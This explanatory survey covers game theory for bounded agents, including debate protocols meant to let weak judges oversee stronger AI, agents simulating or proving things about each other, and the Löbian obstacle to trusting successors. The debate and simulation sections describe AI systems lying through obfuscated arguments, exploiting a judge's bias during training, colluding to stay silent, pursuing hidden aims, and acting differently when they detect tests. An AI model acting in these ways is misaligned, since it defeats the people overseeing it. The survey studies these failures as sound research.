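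In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game and update their beliefs about one another by the laws of probability. They proved that such players eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives a positive probability, or "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. To guarantee that condition, we need a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same class. Game theorists call finding such a class the grain-of-truth problem.

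*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes one small class of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a set round, or until another player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But the class works for only one game and leaves out most ways of playing it. For larger classes, theorists mostly found impossibility results.

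### Reflective oracles

When two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, each simulation starts another, and neither player finishes. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed that both players instead consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the oracle. A player asks whether a program will output "heads" with a probability above p. If the program always finishes, the oracle answers yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below. When the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

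The usual diagonal argument fails if the oracle can answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own output is more likely than not to be "heads", then outputs "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs "heads" with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

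A player can estimate an opponent's probabilities without simulating the opponent, because each question to the oracle halves the range of possible values. Twenty questions narrow a probability to a range about one millionth wide. The player can then calculate a best reply, which is also a program that consults the oracle and so belongs to the same class. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that an agent whose beliefs cover this class has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other such agents "of equal power".

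*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles for players who don't know which game they are playing. Wyeth and colleagues say it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known. They construct a class of strategies that contains all computable strategies and the best replies to any reasonable beliefs about the class. In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies they end up randomizing, although a player who maximizes expected utility never has a reason to prefer a coin toss. When both moves look equally good, the player uses the oracle's output to choose.

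If the game is unknown, the players also need to explore. Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were real. These players also approach an equilibrium in any computable game.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that relies on predictions of its own behavior instead of searching fully through plans. Self-AIXI needs a class of policies that contains its own policy, and its inventors had left open whether such a class exists. Reflective oracles provide one, as does a new variant called a reflective universal inductor.

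Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and so are the strategies of Wyeth and colleagues. A computer can therefore approximate them as closely as we like, but it can't determine how long that will take. All players must also use the same oracle, so they already agree on how to resolve their predictions of one another, which two separately designed agents would have no reason to do. Kosoy and Pathak still call the grain-of-truth problem open, because they want a general and natural class of strategies. Reflective oracles also don't help against a superior opponent, such as one who could foresee the oracle's random answers and so win every round of matching pennies against players who rely on them.

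### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Pathak don't require the agent's hypotheses to describe the opponent fully. Each hypothesis gives only a set of possible probabilities for what will follow each option, and an adversary may choose any of them in every round, after seeing which option the agent picked. Statisticians call such beliefs imprecise. The value of an option is its expected reward if the adversary makes the worst choice allowed, and V* is the highest such value under the true hypothesis. After T rounds, the agent's regret is

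T·V* − (its expected total reward)

Suppose option A's average payoff is between 0.4 and 0.9, option B's is between 0.5 and 0.6, and an opponent decides where in each range the payoff falls. The worst cases are 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so V* is 0.5 and the agent should choose B. The agent only has to learn the ranges, not how the opponent decides or how much computation the opponent uses.

The drawback is that the agent may miss good opportunities. If the opponent would always have let A yield 0.9, an agent that gets 0.5 from B receives 0.4 less per round than it could have, yet has no regret by this definition. In matching pennies, if the options are heads and tails and the opponent may respond with either, V* is −1, so an agent that loses every round has no regret. V* rises to 0 if the options include flipping a fair coin whose result the opponent can't see before responding.

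The agent must also be able to do the calculations. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner for a case where options and outcomes are points in balls, and linear equations connect each option to the average outcomes it allows. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes it considers possible. It repeatedly plays the option that looks best after allowing for bad outcomes in that region, and enlarges the region when the results no longer fit it. Because the region starts small, the learner is optimistic until the adversary does something worse, and it never has to learn about harmful moves the adversary doesn't use.

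The learner's regret over T rounds is at most proportional to √T, apart from logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. Without those factors, the bound for a million rounds is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round. Kosoy and Pathak's method had a bound proportional to T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient learner would imply P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, or if the options form a general shape with flat faces. The simplex case is a serious limitation because the probabilities of any finite list of results form a simplex. In both cases, finding the best option is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best option is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

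### Counting the agent's work

AIXI would gain nothing from building a table of chess endgames, because it has no computational limit and can already work out the value of every position. Sunehag points out that this ideal leaves out the computation an agent can save by reusing results. His work-bounded agents are programs with a stored state that changes over time and may contain data, learned parameters and unfinished computations. Reading observations, updating beliefs and deciding what to compute next all count as work.

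Sunehag defines a problem's work-bounded complexity as the length of the shortest hint that lets an agent reach a given level of performance within w steps, so it depends on the agent's budget. In his example of searching for an n-bit string by testing every possibility, the complexity is about n − log₂ w. With n = 100 and a budget of a trillion tests, the agent needs a hint of about 60 bits.

A work-bounded agent, unlike AIXI, can have good reason to build the endgame table, because the work of building it is spread over many later games. To judge such choices, Sunehag compares whole courses of action over all later tasks. He includes the work of deciding what to build and keep, which Halpern and Pass left out of their model. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, but an agent that itself tried to find the best course of action would face the regress problem again.

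## What can a weaker judge secure from a stronger party?

An agent can use a stronger party's work if it can check that work, and checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding it. Suppose someone offers an agent two 300-digit prime factors of a 600-digit number. The agent can check them by multiplying them together, which takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, far fewer steps than finding the factors. The product of wrong factors won't equal the original number, however much computation went into choosing them, so the agent doesn't have to trust the other party or match its computational budget.

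Many answers are harder to check. The obvious way to check the output of a long computation is to repeat the computation. A judge who can't do that may still be able to settle the question if two stronger parties disagree about the answer.

### A dispute over a million steps

Suppose Alice and Bob have each run the same program for 2²⁰ steps (1,048,576) and report different results. The judge has the program but only enough time to run one step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a halving game for such disputes, which can work like this:

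1. The players agree on the machine's starting state and disagree about its final state.
2. Both players state what the machine looked like halfway through. If their answers match, they continue with the second half of the run, and otherwise with the first half. Either way, they agree about the start of the remaining stretch and disagree about its end.
3. They repeat this until only one step remains, which takes 20 rounds.
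4. The judge runs that step and sees who is wrong.

An honest player who can run the program always wins. If it kept no records, it can recompute each midpoint from the last state both players accepted, which at most doubles its work. The liar's budget doesn't matter, because no amount of computation changes the result of a single step. But the judge needs at least one honest player, because if both report the same false result, there is no dispute for the judge to settle.

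The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit and Bob points to one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for Alice's values of that gate and its two inputs, and doubling the circuit adds one bit.

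### Proofs by questioning

An interactive proof needs only one stronger party, the prover, who may be lying. The judge asks questions that a lying prover can't reliably answer.

Suppose a prover claims that two wines differ, though they taste the same to the judge. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose which wine to pour, then asks the prover which it is. If the wines are identical, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 tests. If they differ and the prover can taste the difference, it passes every time. A judge that can't tell two things apart can therefore become almost certain that they differ by testing a prover that can.

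An honest prover must be able to convince the judge of a true statement, and no prover may convince it of a false one except with small probability. Adi Shamir showed in 1992 that, under these conditions, a prover with unlimited computation can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time.

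*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives two kinds of protocol. Those with statistical soundness resist a cheating prover with unlimited computation. Those with computational soundness need less interaction but resist only cheating provers that run in polynomial time, so a judge who uses one has to be right that the prover is limited in this way.

Shamir's result needs a question with an exact mathematical definition. It doesn't carry over to computations that consult human judgment, because the judge can ask people for answers but has no formula for what they will say. If a conclusion depends on every one of many human answers being right, a single prover can't spare the judge the work of checking them all. Chen and colleagues get around this when the conclusion is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers is wrong. Suppose that fraction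 is 1%. A cheat then has to falsify more than 1% of the answers, and 300 random checks will find a false one about 95% of the time, whether there are ten thousand answers or ten billion. (The full protocols must also ensure that the prover recorded the right questions.)

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed using a second AI system instead. The two systems take opposite sides of a question and take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a superhuman program's move is the best one but can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score.

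In Irving and colleagues' theoretical model of debate, the judge runs in polynomial time and the debaters have unlimited computation. Optimal play then gives the right answer to any PSPACE problem. Chen and colleagues note that this result, unlike Shamir's, still holds when the computation consults human judgment. For real debates, Irving and colleagues rely on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

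In 2020 Beth Barnes described a case where the claim fails, known as the obfuscated-argument problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number x that is the product of two large random primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor of x. Bob can tell with a fast test that x isn't prime, but to win he has to choose a range that contains a factor, then the right part of that range, and so on, which amounts to factoring x. A debater with unlimited computation could do this, but a limited one loses, even though Alice needs almost no computation to make her false claim.

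Doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, prevents this by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. If the argument takes T steps, an honest debater needs about T·log T steps of computation to win, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

That number can still be large. People don't always agree, so one version of the protocol treats each judgment as random. In the paper's example about whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice might predict that three quarters of raters would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters whether they agree with Alice about the flaw and checks whether the share is close to three quarters. How many raters the judge must ask depends on K, which limits how much small shifts in individual judgments can change the conclusion. With K = 1,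 the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgments.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In the 2025 protocol, Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right about the direction and loses it if she is wrong.

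Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time. Her average gain is 0, so she can't benefit from a flaw that she can't find. Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, like the forecasts of Dwork and colleagues.

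Bob needs more computation than Alice to produce such probabilities. With q subclaims per round, the bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof establishes only that a suitable Bob exists, because constructing him by its method would take exponential computation. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests that this is probably unavoidable without further assumptions. It also includes the open question of whether another protocol could require less computation from the players.

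The result holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly if she can answer the subclaims and her arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has an error with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. If the only correct argument Alice can find is unstable, the protocol rejects it.

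Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, get a stronger guarantee with a simpler method. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a 26% chance of finding a false subclaim. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false subclaim could change the result. Bob may then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

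If the debate continues for d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is at least one debate in 1,024, so Bob would have a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once in about 3,000 debates. Checking every subclaim would take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can succeed with far fewer than ρᵈ judgments.

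| Protocol | Human judge | Debaters | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, 2018 | Polynomial time | Unlimited | Optimal play gives the right answer to any PSPACE problem |
| Doubly-efficient, 2023 | Judgments don't grow with the argument's length | Honest side polynomial, liar unlimited | Honest side usually wins if people could check the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator, 2025 | One judgment per debate | Bob needs a multiple of Alice's computation | Alice is right on nearly all questions if she commits first and has stable arguments |
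| Li and colleagues, 2026 | About ρᵈ judgments | Honest Alice can solve the subclaims, lying Alice unlimited | Honesty is the best strategy for both players on every question with a stable argument |

Bob has the least to do in the last protocol, because he only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims and never has to know which of them are false.

### Experiments with real judges

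In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% of the time when two debaters competed to convince it by revealing pixels.

People benefit less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser assigned to defend one answer, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly did better, but with only two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above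 guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In five pairings, a weaker model judged a stronger model's answers to programming or logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a judge gains nothing from a party that is hardly better at the task.

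A judge's mistakes matter more in training, because the model it rewards learns to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

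The critic closed 45% of the gap. When the judge heard a critic, accuracy also held up after its peak instead of falling as it did when the judge worked alone. This matters more than the two extra points at the peak, because someone without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. But the result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored longer text. In theory, honesty wins because the judge decides the last small step correctly, but this judge had a consistent bias that the critic could learn.

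### Choices the task leaves open

A judge who can recognize good answers may still not control which good answer it gets. Many programs can do the same job equally well, and an AI system with some aim of its own could keep choosing the ones that suit it. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, propose a zero-sum game that would make the system choose at random instead:

1. Bob secretly picks a rule that labels some outputs bad.
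2. Alice produces an output without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule doesn't label her output bad, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that his rule doesn't label bad.

Suppose there are 100 top-scoring outputs and both players have unlimited computation. In the only Nash equilibrium, Bob labels one of the 100 at random and Alice picks one at random, so Bob wins one game in 100. As in matching pennies, either player could exploit a pattern in the other's choices. If every harmful output has a harmless near-copy that scores about as well, at least half of Alice's outputs will be harmless.

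The guarantee of one half is weak and assumes unlimited computation. Pfau and Irving say they don't know how well the game works for players with limited computation. They suggest having Bob choose his rule from a small set, such as the rules that a short prompt can express, so that Alice doesn't have to randomize over details like variable names.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter objected that Bob could just as easily label harmless outputs bad, which would give an otherwise always harmless Alice a reason to produce harmful outputs about half the time. The respondent answered that most high-scoring outputs on ordinary tasks are harmless, so choosing randomly among them is mostly harmless too. The respondent also narrowed the goal to stopping Alice from serving the same hidden aim across many tasks, and conceded that preventing every harmful output would require a very strong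 assumption, which probably fails for flaws planted in code.

The commenter preferred to penalize a system for departing from what a skilled person would do. This method requires human examples and could limit the system to human-level performance, which would defeat the purpose of using AI for work it does better than people. Nobody in the discussion had tested the two methods against each other.

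### Mathematical proofs and open-ended work

Checking worked very well for mathematics in 2026. AI systems settled several famous open problems and supplied some of the proofs in Lean, which checks every step against fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on how the system found the proof or how much computation the search took. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

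A mathematical proof is as sensitive as an argument can be, because one false step can ruin it. If a proof has 10,000 steps and one is wrong, a person who samples 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding the error. Lean avoids this problem by checking every step. Human readers are less reliable. An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current version's authors found and fixed.

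Open-ended work has no complete set of rules to check against. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing a social science project. Its instructions may not forbid calculating hundreds of statistics and reporting the most surprising one, but a good researcher would know not to. Such judgments take people time, and people make mistakes, so no one can check every step as Lean does. The judge has to check a sample of steps, which is reliable only if the conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and would still hold despite a few errors. The prover-estimator paper suggests using Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest.

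Sampling also requires errors to be spread out. If 66 papers all rely on the same faulty dataset, they amount to one piece of evidence. UK AISI lists this as an open problem because an AI system might present many pieces of evidence that only look independent.

In most of these results, a limited player is one with little computation. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks whether other models of bounded rationality would give debates different equilibria. It also asks what "more capable" should mean when weaker systems supervise stronger ones, and whether supervision would be impossible under some definitions.

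*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows in a model how much the answer to the first question could matter. The limited judge takes evidence at face value, ignoring that the debaters selected it. Of two possible answers, the true one is slightly easier to support. The debaters choose sides one after another. Each mainly wants the judge to pick its answer but slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. At equilibrium, they all tell the truth if there is an even number of them and all lie if there is an odd number. An even number can split equally, and the truth then wins because its evidence is slightly stronger. With an odd number, one side is always larger and wins, so the debaters settle on the false answer, which they prefer.

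## What if the stronger party can simulate or replace the agent?

An opponent or overseer with more computation than the agent can run a copy of the agent's program to find out what the agent will do. A successor with more computation can take over the agent's work, and the agent may have to decide whether to approve the successor.

### Paying to look inside

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds an option to an ordinary two-player game by letting one player give up c units of payoff to simulate the other, learn exactly what it will do, and play the best reply.

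In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and a company offers her an AI assistant to invest it. The table lists Alice's payoff first and the company's second, in thousands of dollars.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusted the AI, the company would do better by having it defect. She therefore walks out, and both get 0.

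Now suppose the company shares the AI's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. If the AI always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and the company would then gain by having it defect. In equilibrium, both sides randomize:

1. Cooperation earns the company 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Defection earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates. The two are equally good on average if she trusts blindly one time in six and simulates otherwise.
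2. Let d be the chance that the AI defects. Blind trust earns Alice 25 − 125d on average, and simulating earns her 25 − 25d − 7. These are equal when d = 0.07.

Alice then averages 16.25 and the company 25, so simulation makes both better off. The old outcome remains possible. If the AI defects at least 72% of the time, Alice's best choice is to walk out without simulating.

Alice simulates five times in six at any price between 0 and 20, because that rate makes the company indifferent between an AI that cooperates and one that defects. As the price falls, the AI's defection rate falls in proportion. At a price of 1, the AI defects 1% of the time and Alice earns 23.75, while the company still earns 25. Above a price of 20, she walks out.

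### Who gains when an agent is predictable?

Predictability helps the company because Alice's lack of trust is the only obstacle to a deal. Other games turn out differently. The table below lists the simulator's payoff first.

| Game | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, at a price of 7 | 0, 0 | 16.25, 25 |
| Matching pennies, at a price of 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.9, −1 |
| Commitment game, free | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
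| Shared business, at a low price | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, including matching pennies, the option to simulate the opponent never hurts the simulator or helps the opponent.

In the commitment game, the simulator picks up or down and the other player picks left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

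Without simulation, left is better for the second player whatever the simulator does, so the simulator picks down and gets 2. If the simulator is sure to look first, the second player can pick right. The simulator's best reply is then up, which gives it only 1. The option to simulate can therefore hurt the simulator even when it is free and voluntary. (When simulation is free, the original equilibrium also survives.)

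In the last game, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The first partner would then keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. With 456,976 possible passwords and jail for a wrong guess, the second partner normally has no reason to try. But if the second partner could simulate how the first chooses a password, they would steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, which leaves both worse off.

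### A coin the simulator cannot copy

In all these examples, simulation reveals the agent's actual move, even if the agent chose it at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers agents with private random bits, so a simulator learns only the probability of each move. In matching pennies, the simulator then learns only that the agent tosses a fair coin, which doesn't help it win. A random password is also safe again, so the business can go ahead.

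But private randomness removes the benefit of simulation in the trust game. In the paper's version, cooperation earns each side 20, and defection takes 100 from Alice and gives it to the company. An AI that cooperates 99% of the time is still worth trusting, so the company has no reason to supply one that always cooperates. It can lower the rate to 100/120, or about 83.3%, before Alice would rather walk out. At that rate she gains nothing on average from trusting the AI, so she won't pay to simulate it, and without the simulation she walks out.

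Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the AI partially. Suppose the AI can't tell how far she trusts it, and partial trust earns each side 10 if the AI cooperates but moves 25 from Alice to the company if it defects. If the AI cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice switches from full to partial trust, which earns the company less. The company therefore has a reason not to lower the cooperation rate below 88%, where full trust earns Alice about 5.9 on average. If simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both sides profit. The company usually supplies the 88% AI but occasionally supplies one that always defects, and Alice sometimes simulates the AI and sometimes trusts it partially without simulating it.

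An agent that expects hostile opponents should therefore keep its random bits private, but one that needs others to trust it may do better without private randomness, if it can show that it has none.

Simulation also fails if the other side supplies false code, or if the agent can tell that it is being simulated and behaves differently. For such cases, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player observes, the equilibria in which nobody randomizes have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. Alice then walks out. Tests of an AI system have the same weakness if the system can distinguish them from real use.

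### Programs that read each other's code

Mutual simulation may never end, but Moshe Tennenholtz studied simpler ways for programs to use each other's code in 2004. A pair of programs that can read each other is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program. In the prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves meet this condition. But if one programmer adds a comment, both programs defect because their code no longer matches.

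*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a less fragile program. It cooperates immediately 1% of the time. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each starts a chain of about 100 nested runs on average. The last run cooperates, and every earlier one copies it. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 4. A player who switches to always defecting then averages 1.03 instead of 3.

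With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which determines how deep the simulations go. They prove that without a shared sequence, simulation can't sustain every outcome that program equilibria allow.

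An agent can't simulate an opponent whose program takes too long to run, but a proof about what the program will do can be much shorter than a run of it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) analyzes a program called FairBot, which checks every proof of at most k characters in a fixed formal system S, such as a version of arithmetic. FairBot cooperates if one of these proofs shows that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as S proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

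Two FairBots cooperate with each other whenever k is large enough. This is surprising because each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, so one would expect both to fail. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two FairBots would do, all of them initially gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument.

The explanation is a bounded version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem concerns statements p for which S can prove "if p is provable, then p is true". For every such statement, S can also prove p itself. Let p be the statement that two FairBots with budget k cooperate. The proof runs roughly as follows:

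1. S can prove that if p has a proof of at most k characters, then p is true, because both programs would find the proof and cooperate.
2. Choose a smaller limit g, far below k but far above the number of digits in k. Construct a sentence ψ that refers to itself and means "if ψ has a proof of at most g characters, then p is true".
3. Suppose ψ has such a proof. S can then also prove that this proof exists, using far fewer than k characters. Together, the two proofs give a proof of p that fits within k characters, so by step 1, p is true.
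4. Step 3 has established that if ψ has a proof of at most g characters, then p is true. That is what ψ means, so S has proved ψ.
5. This proof of ψ is the same for every large k, except that it has to write out k. Its length therefore grows only like log k, and for large k it fits within g characters. By step 3, p is true.

Critch also proves that two different programs can cooperate in this way even if their budgets differ. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and both budgets must be large enough.

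### How large a proof budget is enough?

Nobody has worked out how large k must be for a standard formal system, and Levine lists this as an open problem. The budget also limits only the length of proofs, not the time spent finding them. Searching through every proof of even 1,000 characters would take far too long, and Hutter's algorithms have the same problem. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what such programs would do instead of running them. AI agents wrote most of their project's 159,000 lines, and Lean verified the results.

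One of these results concerns FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions when they play each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates, whatever the budget.

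Some facts about a search with budget k have no proof of k characters or fewer. Consider a program that searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would find it and cooperate, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So no such proof exists, and the program defects. This can be proved in S by checking every possible proof of at most k characters, but any proof of it in S is longer than k characters.

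FairBot may therefore defect against an opponent that is going to cooperate. If the opponent cooperates only because its own search has failed, FairBot has to prove that the search fails. Whether FairBot can do this with the same budget as its opponent is an open question about proof lengths, but a FairBot with a sufficiently larger budget can. A party with a large budget can thus confirm things about a weaker party that the weaker party may be unable to confirm about an equal.

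Cooperation between programs isn't always desirable. Debate, for example, depends on two AI systems exposing each other's errors, and they could instead agree to stay silent. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with small sets of programs, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other. The researchers suggest that designers of oversight methods should control how much AI systems can learn about one another.

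### Approving a better reasoner

An agent considering handing its work to a better successor usually can't simulate the successor first. If the agent could predict every decision the successor would make, it could make those decisions itself. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Vingean reflection, a criterion under which an agent trusts that its future self will use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals, without predicting its exact actions. Similarly, a beginner at chess can expect a grandmaster to win without foreseeing any of the moves.

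Classical decision theory cannot model this kind of trust because it assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent that knows its successor will act optimally can already work out what the successor will do.

The successor may build its own successor, and so on, so the first agent has to trust every agent in the chain. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, uses the word "tiling" for agents that repeatedly create similar or slightly better versions of themselves.

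### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent M takes an action only after it has proved in S that the action is safe. A proposed successor M′ follows the same rule and uses the same system, but finds proofs much faster. M must prove that M′ will act safely before it hands over control:

1. M knows that M′ acts only after finding a proof in S that its action is safe.
2. M can therefore conclude that S proves the safety of every action M′ takes.
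3. To conclude that these actions really are safe, M needs the principle "if S proves that an action is safe, then it is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this principle for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe.
5. M therefore can't approve M′ by a general argument. It has to predict the actions of M′ and prove each one safe, which is the work it wanted to delegate.

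Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. M can't avoid it by adding the principle in step 3 to S for all statements. The strengthened system would prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes an even simpler case. M can't act on a statement just because it learns that M′ has proved it, even if M knows that M′ reasons correctly in S. M can't trust its own reasoning in general either. M can check a proof that M′ shows it, as a weak judge checks a stronger party's answer, but it can't check every proof that M′ will find after taking over.

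Löb's theorem, which blocks trust here, also lets FairBots cooperate. For two FairBots, "if it is provable, then it is true" holds because the programs act on the proof and so make its conclusion true. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety, because proving that an action is safe doesn't make it safe.

A limit on proof length doesn't remove the obstacle. By Critch's theorem, if S could prove for every k that a safety statement is true whenever it has a proof of at most k characters, then S could already prove the statement for all large k. For one fixed limit, S can check all the proofs within it and show that none leads to a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues note that nobody knows how long this demonstration must be. If it is longer than the limit, M needs a larger proof budget than M′ to trust M′, although M′ is supposed to be the better reasoner.

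### What each way round gives up

M can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If S₂ consists of S₁ plus the assumption that whatever S₁ proves is true, then an agent that reasons in S₂ can trust one that reasons in S₁. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that each agent in such a chain must be able to prove less than the one before. If S₃ to S₁₀₀ are built the same way, an agent that uses S₁₀₀ can begin a chain of at most 99 successors, the last of which uses S₁, however fast their machines are.

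Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions in which successors keep their full proving power. But according to *Embedded Agency*, results on Vingean reflection cover only limited kinds of agents, such as satisficers, and don't yet give a comparable guarantee for agents that want the best available outcome.

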